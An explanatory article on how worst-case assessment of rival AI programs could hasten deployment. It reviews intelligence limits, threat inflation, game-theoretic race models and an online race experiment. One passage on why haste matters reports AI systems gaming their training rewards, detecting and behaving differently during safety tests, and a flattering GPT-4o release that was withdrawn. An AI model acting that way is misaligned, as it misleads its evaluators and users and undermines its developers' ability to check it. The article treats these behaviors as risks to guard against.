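# Worst-case assessment of rival AI programs and hasty deployment

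## What worst-case assessment is and how it could hasten deployment

Worst-case assessment means planning as if a rival had the most dangerous capability or intention that the evidence does not rule out. Military planners have often worked this way against weapons they could not count, as in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are in the United States and China. Neither government can see most of what the other country's developers are doing, and the developers can see little of one another's work.

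Some researchers fear that governments and companies will fill this gap by assuming the worst, and that this will lead to hasty deployment. Deployment is hasty when a developer releases an AI system, or people rely on it internally or militarily, before the safety work the developer would otherwise have required is done. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. Much of that fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Governments can also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival, in which case they may neglect their defenses and learn the truth too late to respond.

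### A chain of five links

The claim that worst-case assessment hastens deployment breaks into five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | What would confirm it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's program is secret | Developers keep strong models and key methods to themselves for long periods | Releases, papers and leaks soon bring most capabilities into the open |
| Estimates of the program are uncertain | Competent analysts with the same data disagree widely, and later disclosures surprise them | Independent estimates agree, and later disclosures bear them out |
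| Analysts or leaders read the uncertainty pessimistically | Errors run mostly toward overrating the rival, or leaders plan on the top of the range | Errors fall evenly on both sides, or run toward complacency |
| Leaders feel they must move sooner | Records show leaders bringing dates forward because of what a rival might have | Leaders respond by spying, negotiating, waiting or guarding their own systems |
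| Developers shorten safety work | A developer drops or cuts tests that its own rules required | The date moves but the tests stay the same |

The claim depends on all five links. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, and the links are probably not independent. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing itself promotes secrecy, so haste could worsen the ignorance that caused it.

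Haste can also have other causes. A company may hurry because a competitor is taking its customers. A government may hurry because a rival has openly shown a strong model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, in which case the government is responding to evidence. The best test is whether leaders slow down when they learn that a rival is far behind. If they keep the same pace, fear of hidden progress was probably not what drove them.

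### What an outsider can and cannot see

Analysts can count missile silos and bombers in satellite images, but AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and even direct tests of its capabilities are imprecise. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps writes that the progress that matters happens in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders have trouble assessing it.

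Published models are the best evidence of what a developer can build. Anyone can question them, and if the developer publishes a model's trained parameters (an open-weight model), anyone can run and test it themselves. Testing a model shows the minimum its developer can build, but even that minimum is uncertain. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, notes that many tasks a model fails with little reasoning become possible once it has enough computing power to work through them. An outsider who tests with little computing power may therefore underestimate what the owner can do with the same model. Research papers also help, but they contain only the methods a developer chose to disclose.

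Developers train and run AI on compute, meaning chips and processing power. A handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and observers can detect the construction and electricity that large data centers need. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that companies and countries can already make informed estimates of how much compute others have. He also lists what those estimates leave out: a country may control a data center in another country, observers have difficulty verifying what the chips are doing, and a developer with better algorithms gets more from the same hardware.

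Outsiders cannot see unreleased models, most training methods, or how a developer uses its own AI internally. They have to infer intentions from speeches, budgets and behavior. Eric Drexler, in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, adds some less obvious unknowns: what a rival has stolen, what it knows about one's own AI, and whether to trust what one's own intelligence agencies claim to know. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had access to critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

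How bad the worst case can be depends heavily on how much compute a dangerous advance requires. If it requires an enormous cluster, visible chips and power lines limit what a rival could be hiding. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that advances inside a small data center could be essentially impossible to see from outside. A planner who assumes the worst would then have very little evidence to limit that assumption. However, Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

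### Telling caution from bias and exaggeration

Suppose a Chinese company's best public model is six months behind the leading American models. An American official who sets a release date as if the company had a secret model that had already caught up is making a worst-case assessment. Whether that is sensible depends on how much uncertainty the evidence leaves and on what the official gives up by hurrying.

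Mirror-imaging is a different error, the assumption that a rival reasons as you do and wants what you want. Intelligence agencies have worried about such errors for decades; *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for the CIA. *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis*, an encyclopedia article that draws on his work, lists mirror-imaging as the most common trap rooted in an analyst's own personality. For example, an American who believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world might conclude that China's leaders must believe it too and must be racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American policymakers and technology leaders projecting their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. (Transformer's main funder also backed two of the research groups whose influence the article describes.)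 Mirror-imaging can just as easily produce false comfort, as when a cautious developer assumes that a rival runs the same safety tests and would stop at the same warning signs.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the available evidence supports. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had told US intelligence officials from 2017 on that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which retells that report, Altman said he had "heard things" when asked for his source. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program and that one official called the claim a sales pitch. On this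 account, the claim was threat inflation whether or not Altman believed it, because it went beyond the evidence he could offer.

In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so the other side responds in kind. Kreps, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to race to AGI. Its members could regard the program as protection against China, while Chinese leaders could read it as a bid for dominance and start their own. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race may push China into one that it is not yet running.

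A hypothetical example shows how honest caution differs from bias and deliberate exaggeration. Suppose the evidence supports a one in ten chance that a rival is within months of AGI. A cautious planner keeps that estimate but prepares anyway, because the loss would be so large. A biased analyst drifts to one in two without learning anything new. Someone who inflates the threat tells a minister that the chance is one in two, whatever the evidence supports. All three may recommend the same policy, but they can be distinguished by their written probabilities, their records of past errors and their willingness to name sources. If a company profits from alarm, that is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't prove them false. Transformer acknowledges that some people who speak of a race with China sincerely believe in it.

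### From fear to speed

Pessimism about a rival does not by itself lead to haste. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) urge American leaders to plan now for the hardest outcomes because earlier administrations failed to do so and had to scramble. Such planning does not require skipping safety tests. Pruet and colleagues say the important variable is how much time leaders think they have. A nation that believes it has time to respond to an AI-based disruption is less likely to take drastic action, while one that expects its opponent to gain an imminent advantage may find preventive war attractive. They add that poor awareness of a rival can also lead to complacency.

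The case for speed rests on the value of being first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a claim from a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the first country to lead in AI gains compounding advantages that others cannot overcome. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a subtler argument in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to work on safety when the danger was greatest. If both claims are right, moving quickly now would allow the country to be more cautious later.

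Both premises are open to dispute. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military gains from AGI are easy to overstate and that the first mover's advantage is smaller than it looks, since wartime opponents adapt. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leader uses its lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because they see little concern in the current US administration for aligning very advanced AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind in the race were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

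Worst-case reasoning that leads to haste is usually selective. The evidence rules out neither a secret breakthrough by a rival nor a dangerous flaw in one's own system. A planner who assumed the worst about both would have to weigh a reason to hurry against a reason to wait.

### Why haste matters

Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers shape a model's behavior largely by rewarding outputs that look right, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, and that many different goals can produce the same good behavior during training. Testing is meant to reveal these differences, but frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior in response. A clean result from a short test is therefore weak evidence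 that a system is aligned.

When a model misbehaves in a safety test, staff have to find out why, retrain it, check that retraining fixed the fault rather than just hiding it, and set up monitoring for any remaining problems. A compressed schedule leaves less time for each step. Developers can then deploy a misaligned system that a longer process would have caught, perhaps with access to code, money or weapons.

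Experienced teams with better tools may do the same work faster, so a short process need not be careless. Brundage considers this possibility in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. By 2025 companies were reporting outside testing periods of days to weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He argues that if maturing methods fully explained the change, companies would be fixing more known or easily found problems before release. He cites counterexamples such as a flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to withdraw. His inference is reasonable but inconclusive, because wider use also reveals more faults. His evidence also concerns commercial rivals, and does not show that fear of a secret foreign program shortened anyone's tests.

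Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of speed. She sees the murky period before AGI arrives as the dangerous one, because states are most likely to misjudge each other then, and a faster race would shorten it. She argues that this would help only if there is enough openness for rivals to follow one another's progress. If racing makes developers more secretive, as Rendall and colleagues expect, that condition would not be met.

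### Public release, internal use and military use

Public release is the easiest kind of deployment to study. It has a date, often a published safety report, and many users who quickly find faults. A company can withdraw a model it hosts on its own servers, but it cannot recall open weights once others have copied them.

Internal use has no such date, and outsiders may never learn how much testing a developer did before using an unreleased model to write code or help build its successor. Holding back a public release therefore doesn't prove that a developer is being cautious. A company that feared a hidden rival might keep its best model secret and rely on it more heavily, and if that model were misaligned, it could affect the models that come after it.

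Military use can closely follow a model's public release. In a January memo, the US Department of War (2026) ordered arrangements to field the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The memo listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

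In the same memo, the Department of War writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment", which might refer to the behavior of AI models or to agreement among offices. Either way, the order to cut back testing supports the last link in the chain more directly than the earlier ones. The department describes the United States as ahead and tells its staff to build on that lead, so the memo is evidence that it was willing to reduce checks to move faster, but not that a worst-case estimate of China's hidden AI was the reason.

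## Formal models of racing against a rival whose progress is uncertain

Planning for the worst about a rival is sometimes the right decision, depending on how bad it would be to come second, how bad an accident would be, and how likely the rival is to arrive first. An author who builds a formal model has to state each of these, so the models are useful for finding the assumption on which an argument for speed depends. They are weak evidence about actual leaders, because the players in them calculate perfectly and want only what the modeler has specified. Learning how people behave in race games requires experiments.

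### A break-even rule for rushing

Suppose a government could deploy a powerful AI system today or delay it for six months to finish testing. Rushing pays if

p × a × V > r × L

where p is the chance that the rival gets there during the delay, V is the loss from being second, a is the share of that loss that rushing averts, r is the accident risk that rushing adds, and L is the cost of an accident.

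If r = 2%, L = 100, V = 20 and a = 0.5, the expected loss from rushing is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If the rival were certain to arrive during the delay, rushing would save 0.5 × 20 = 10. Rushing is therefore worthwhile only if p, the probability that the rival arrives during the delay, is above 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. An analyst who puts p at 5% will advise waiting, while a worst-case planner with the same evidence sets p at 100% and rushes.

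If V is 200 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 2%. A government that honestly estimates p at 5% then makes no error by rushing. An observer who saw only the haste could not tell whether the government had exaggerated p or sincerely believed that coming second would be ruinous.

Much of the dispute is therefore about V. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that people may overstate it, because even a country with a large lead in AGI could not safely invade a rival with well-protected nuclear forces and would have limited power to coerce it. He therefore sees less reason for extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object more broadly in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. In terms of the rule, they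 think that r × L is higher and V is lower than racers suppose, and that there are options besides rushing and waiting.

V and L may also rise together. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a possible US race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that the assumptions that might motivate the race, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also imply that it is extremely dangerous. It would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, a planner who raises V to 200 can't leave L at 100. With V = 200 and L = 1,000, the threshold is back at 20%.

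A worst-case planner also has to estimate a. If the rival is so far ahead that rushing would barely help, a might be 0.1. Then even if p = 1, the benefit of rushing is only 1 × 0.1 × 20 = 2, which equals the expected loss from an accident. The case for haste is strongest when the planner believes the rival is close but still beatable, which is less pessimistic than the worst case.

The rule assumes the rival's speed is fixed. A real rival may see the first side hurrying and hurry too, which would raise p for both. Modelers study this with game theory by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

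### Three states of knowledge

Much of the later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
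4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which hits every team.
5. A winner whose AI works gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives everyone 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus the enmity.

Enmity is how much a team loses when its rival wins safely. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards the two as equally bad.

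A high μ means that teams differ a lot in capability, so a team gains relatively little by cutting safety. When μ is near 0, cutting safety is almost the only way to win, and teams take no precautions in equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three states of knowledge. The table gives their results for two teams, with the disaster risk calculated for two sets of values.

| What the teams know | Safety chosen (at most 1) | Risk if enmity = 1, μ = 2 | Risk if enmity = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
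|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ ÷ (2 × enmity) | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own (private information) | Own capability ÷ (1 + enmity) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's (public information) | For the leader, the gap ÷ enmity | 42% | 67% |

The formula for public information comes from comparing the second team's payoffs from overtaking the leader and from letting it win. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must drop its own safety just below s − 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − 0.3 from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − enmity) × s. These payoffs are equal when s = 0.3 ÷ enmity. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by overtaking it, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to do so.

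Complete ignorance is never riskier than private or public information in this model. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Frontier developers now know much more about what their own systems can do, so the comparison that matters today is between private and public information. Which of these is riskier depends on enmity and μ, as the two right-hand columns show.

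In the private case, each team does not know its rival's capability, but it knows the range of possible values and weights each value by its probability rather than assuming the worst. The 33% and 78% in the table therefore come from teams that reason carefully and without bias. Uncertainty about a rival can be dangerous even when neither team is pessimistic, and worst-case assessment would be a further error that the model does not include.

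### When better intelligence lowers risk and when it raises it

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up for two states and add a measure of decisiveness, m, which is how strongly a small lead in performance determines who wins. Performance is again capability minus safety. A state's chance of winning is

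1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55% when m = 1, 77% when m = 6 and 98% when m = 20. When m is zero the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Each state then picks the safety level that maximizes its expected payoff:

(chance of winning × own safety) + (chance of losing × rival's safety × (1 − enmity))

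Cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning but makes victory worth less. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety gains almost nothing, so both states stay careful. As decisiveness rises, cutting safety becomes more tempting and the race generally becomes more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is low, but that private information is safer when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch occurs at about m = 6. The difference does not keep widening as decisiveness rises further. For the same enmity and μ, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of about 49% in both cases.

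Better intelligence about a rival can either lower or raise the risk of disaster. An example at very high decisiveness shows the first effect. Suppose two states have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with enmity at 0.9. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 ÷ 1.9 = 0.47, and the disaster risk is 53%. If they learn each other's capabilities, the leader sees that it is far ahead and raises its safety level to 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89, which reduces the risk to 11%.

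Now suppose the capabilities are 1.3 and 1.2. With private information, the leader knows it is strong and expects to beat most possible rivals, so it chooses a safety level of 0.68 and runs a 32% risk. If it then learns from an accurate intelligence report that its rival is only 0.1 behind, it cuts safety to 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11, and the risk rises to 89%.

Decisiveness (m) matters because it affects close races most. When two states know that they are nearly level and m is high, a tiny cut in safety almost settles the race, so both keep cutting. If m falls, the same cut has little effect on who wins, and both quickly become careful again. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind, and their choices respond more slowly to m.

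Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low in the early stages of a field and high when the remaining steps are clear, as with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 that uncertainty had narrowed, and the American government went ahead with heavy funding. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, describes AI progress as coming largely from applying more compute and data to methods that already work. If so, decisiveness may already be fairly high. If AGI still needs new ideas, decisiveness is lower, and rivals would be safer knowing their relative positions.

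Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical cases that fit this pattern, though they chose them to illustrate the model, not to test it. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind, hurried its own program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 and set off no race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also interpret the American response to the supposed missile gap as that of a state that wrongly thought it was behind.

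In one extension of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less cautious than in the basic model. This version may fit AI better, since a developer that is behind can still do harm with a system it uses only internally.

### What a misjudged gap does

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the game for states whose beliefs fit the information they have, and do not study a state that is simply wrong about its rival. Putting a mistaken belief into their formula therefore goes beyond their results, but it illustrates how worst-case assessment could cause a disaster.

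At very high decisiveness, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if enmity is 0.9 and the leader is actually ahead by 0.6, its safety level is about 0.67.

| What the leader believes | Leader's safety | Who wins | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is ahead by 0.6 (correct) | 0.67 | Leader | 33% |
| It is ahead by only 0.18 | 0.20 | Leader | 80% |
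| It is behind by 0.18 | 0.02 | Leader | 98% |
| It is ahead by 0.9 | 1.00 | Rival | 60% to 93% |

A leader who believes the gap is 0.18 chooses a safety level of 0.18 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. It would also have won with a safety level of 0.67, so the extra 47 percentage points of risk gain it nothing. A leader who mistakenly thinks it is behind chooses an even lower safety level, because the side that is behind multiplies the leader's safety level by 1 minus enmity to set its own.

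The last row shows the opposite error. A leader who overestimates its lead takes full precautions, and its score falls far enough for the rival to overtake it. If the rival chooses the safety level that suits the true gap, 0.07, the disaster risk is 93%. If the rival has discovered the leader's mistake, it only needs to keep its safety level just below 0.4 to win, and the risk is about 60%. With these numbers, overestimating the lead is roughly as dangerous as underestimating it, and the leader also loses the race.

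The results in the table are dramatic because the assumptions are extreme. Enmity is close to its maximum, the slightest lead settles the race, and only the chosen safety level prevents a disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, a leader who thought it was ahead by 0.18 would choose a safety level of 0.6 and run a 40% risk of disaster. If it had known its true lead, it would have taken full precautions.

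Lowering enmity therefore makes firms more careful whether or not their estimates are accurate. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. If firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.9 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.56. A leader who wrongly believes it is ahead by 0.18 would then choose a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2. The pledge helps even if firms learn nothing more about their rivals, but they have to believe that the winner will pay.

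### Sides that are behind

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the trailing state is nearly as capable as the leader, it is willing to cut corners for a chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

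In that model, each side can see how much the other knows. If leaders have to guess instead, the result suggests that it is dangerous for a state to believe a hated rival is just ahead, because that belief gives it a reason to gamble. If it believes the rival is far out of reach, it may give up, in which case exaggerating the rival's lead reduces haste. The break-even rule showed the same pattern, since rushing was pointless against a rival that could not be caught.

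Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology safer can partly fail or even backfire, because states may then deploy versions they would have held back. Under the break-even rule, if better methods cut the added accident risk r from 2% to 0.5%, the threshold in the first example falls from 20% to 5%. A government that puts p at 10% would then rush instead of waiting, which raises the accident risk it adds from zero to 0.5%.

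### Whether caution helps if the rival races anyway

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models a race in which two countries each make one choice, either to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents catastrophic risk. If only one accelerates, the other still has a probability x, below one half, of being first.

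Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game. Each wants to match the other, so mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

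If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, accelerating gains 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. With c = 1, both countries accelerate whatever they believe about each other, so better intelligence would change nothing. With c = 4, a country should accelerate only if it puts the chance that its rival is accelerating above 1 − 2.4 ÷ 4, or 40%. A country that estimates 30% would stay cautious, but a worst-case planner who treats the rival's acceleration as certain would start the race that both wanted to avoid.

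So the claim that worst-case assessment causes haste holds only if leaders fear accidents enough to hold back when they trust their rival to do the same. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they assume complete information and shared perceptions of the risks, so the 40% threshold comes from extending their model to a case they leave for later work.

They also let the game repeat until AGI arrives, with AI bringing smaller benefits along the way. When the countries stick to fixed strategies, caution is easier to sustain if AGI seems distant. With c = 1 in the example above and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, caution is stable if its smaller benefits exceed those of accelerating by at least 0.16 per round. With a 50% chance, the difference has to be at least 1.4. An exaggerated belief that AGI is imminent could therefore undo restraint even if nobody exaggerated the rival's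 position.

The RAND model's result depends heavily on the assumption that a single reckless country imposes the whole cost c on both, even if the careful country wins. Once a country believes that its rival is accelerating, its own caution can't prevent that cost and only lowers its chance of being first. Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each side chooses when to deploy. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so the harm doesn't affect the choice between going first and being beaten, and rational racers deploy early.

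In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, only the winner's precautions count, so a careful leader that wins makes the world safer. Whether a leader facing a reckless rival should be careful depends on whether this assumption or the RAND assumption is closer to the truth. The winner's choices matter most if the main danger is the first system to reach some very high level of capability, but the RAND assumption is closer if many half-tested systems could each cause a catastrophe.

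Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. Each either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The cost of a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause, because the expected cost of a catastrophe is too high.
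- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to pause.
- The leader pauses and the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a high enough cost makes a state pause even if its rival keeps racing, which can't happen in the RAND model. They also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would win. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that races are safer when decisiveness is low. Uncertainty about the technology can therefore make states race less, even while uncertainty about the rival makes them race harder.

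The 15% is an assumption based on surveys in which researchers disagreed widely. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. The paper's conclusion that a pause can be rational holds only if leaders believe that losing control would be very harmful, and the authors concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited.

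Companies may race even without an exaggerated fear of one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, summarizes the result as showing that a high degree of competition can make the race riskier.

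Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why executives who warn about AI also invest billions of dollars in it, and the explanation doesn't involve hidden programs. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too.

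In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding rivals can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how much capability matters (μ). With private information and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when μ = 6. At the higher value, only weak teams take risks, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

### Is ambiguity or speed the danger?

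Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what makes the race dangerous, and the models help clarify where they differ. Kreps would shorten the uncertain period before AGI by making the race faster and more open. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, partly because changes come too fast for governments to manage a crisis.

Brundage's chapter in Kreps and colleagues also argues that competition over a technology with both civilian and military uses could encourage worst-case assumptions about an adversary's progress and intentions. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence, but Brundage predicts that AI will change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

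Kreps and Brundage assume different timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so in her argument a faster race removes years of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, very little of the uncertain period is left to shorten, and that remaining time is the time available for safety work.

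Kreps and Brundage also make different assumptions about openness. For Kreps, it means published tests, figures on the scale of training and similar signs. In the models' terms, she wants to move from private to public information. That should reduce the risk of an accident when decisiveness is low, but could increase the risk late in a close and hostile race. She recognizes that openness is hard to achieve, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may end up at a disadvantage. Brundage also wants more openness, through audits and inspection, but he would use it to enforce common safety standards.

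Part of the disagreement is about which harm to prevent. Kreps is mainly worried about crises and war, while the race models measure accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in models of ordinary arms races, better information about a rival's strength tends to reduce the risk of conflict. The same intelligence report could therefore make war less likely and an AI accident more likely, and a government would have to decide which it feared more.

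In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on the actual rate of progress toward AGI than on what decision-makers believe about it. A state might attack a rival's AI program to stop progress that was only imagined. His subject is preventive attack, but the point applies equally to hasty deployment. A leader acts on an estimate of p, of the gap or of decisiveness, and the true value affects the decision only by changing that estimate.

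Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Leaders who thought this way would see little loss in being second, so they would have little reason to rush even if they were certain to lose the race. An American planner who assumed that they thought like Americans, an error known as mirror-imaging, would overestimate the risks they would take.

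## Behavioral experiments and strategic simulation games

Some researchers have recorded the choices people make in simplified races and crises. To test worst-case assessment this way, an experimenter would have to vary only what players believe about a rival's hidden progress. Most existing studies test related questions instead.

### A race for small stakes

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and had them act as rival technology companies. The rules were as follows:

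1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Unsafe also pays more immediately. A player earns 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival, 2 if both choose Unsafe, 1 if both choose Safe, and 0.6 for choosing Safe against an Unsafe rival.
3. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knows which round will be the last.
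4. The player with more steps wins 100 points, worth £2. If they tie, each gets 50.
5. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

If the maximum risk is 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser does not face this risk, and one player's setback never hurts the other.

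Even the slightest lead wins, as in a race model with very high decisiveness. In a nine-round game against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move doubles a player's prize from 50 points to 100. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that move adds only 10%. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they tie and both face the maximum risk. The table compares the expected earnings of two such players with those of two careful players in a game of average length. The last column shows participants' actual choices from the second round on.

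| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones when the maximum is 10%, so choosing Unsafe is hardly a mistake in that case. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time when the maximum was 90%, even though two reckless players then lose nearly everything.

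The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and they expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after players had not behaved as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two, but other differences between the groups may explain this. The researchers recruited the groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that accounted for nationality, other personal characteristics and the pairing of players, the difference was not statistically significant.

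### Reacting to a visible rival

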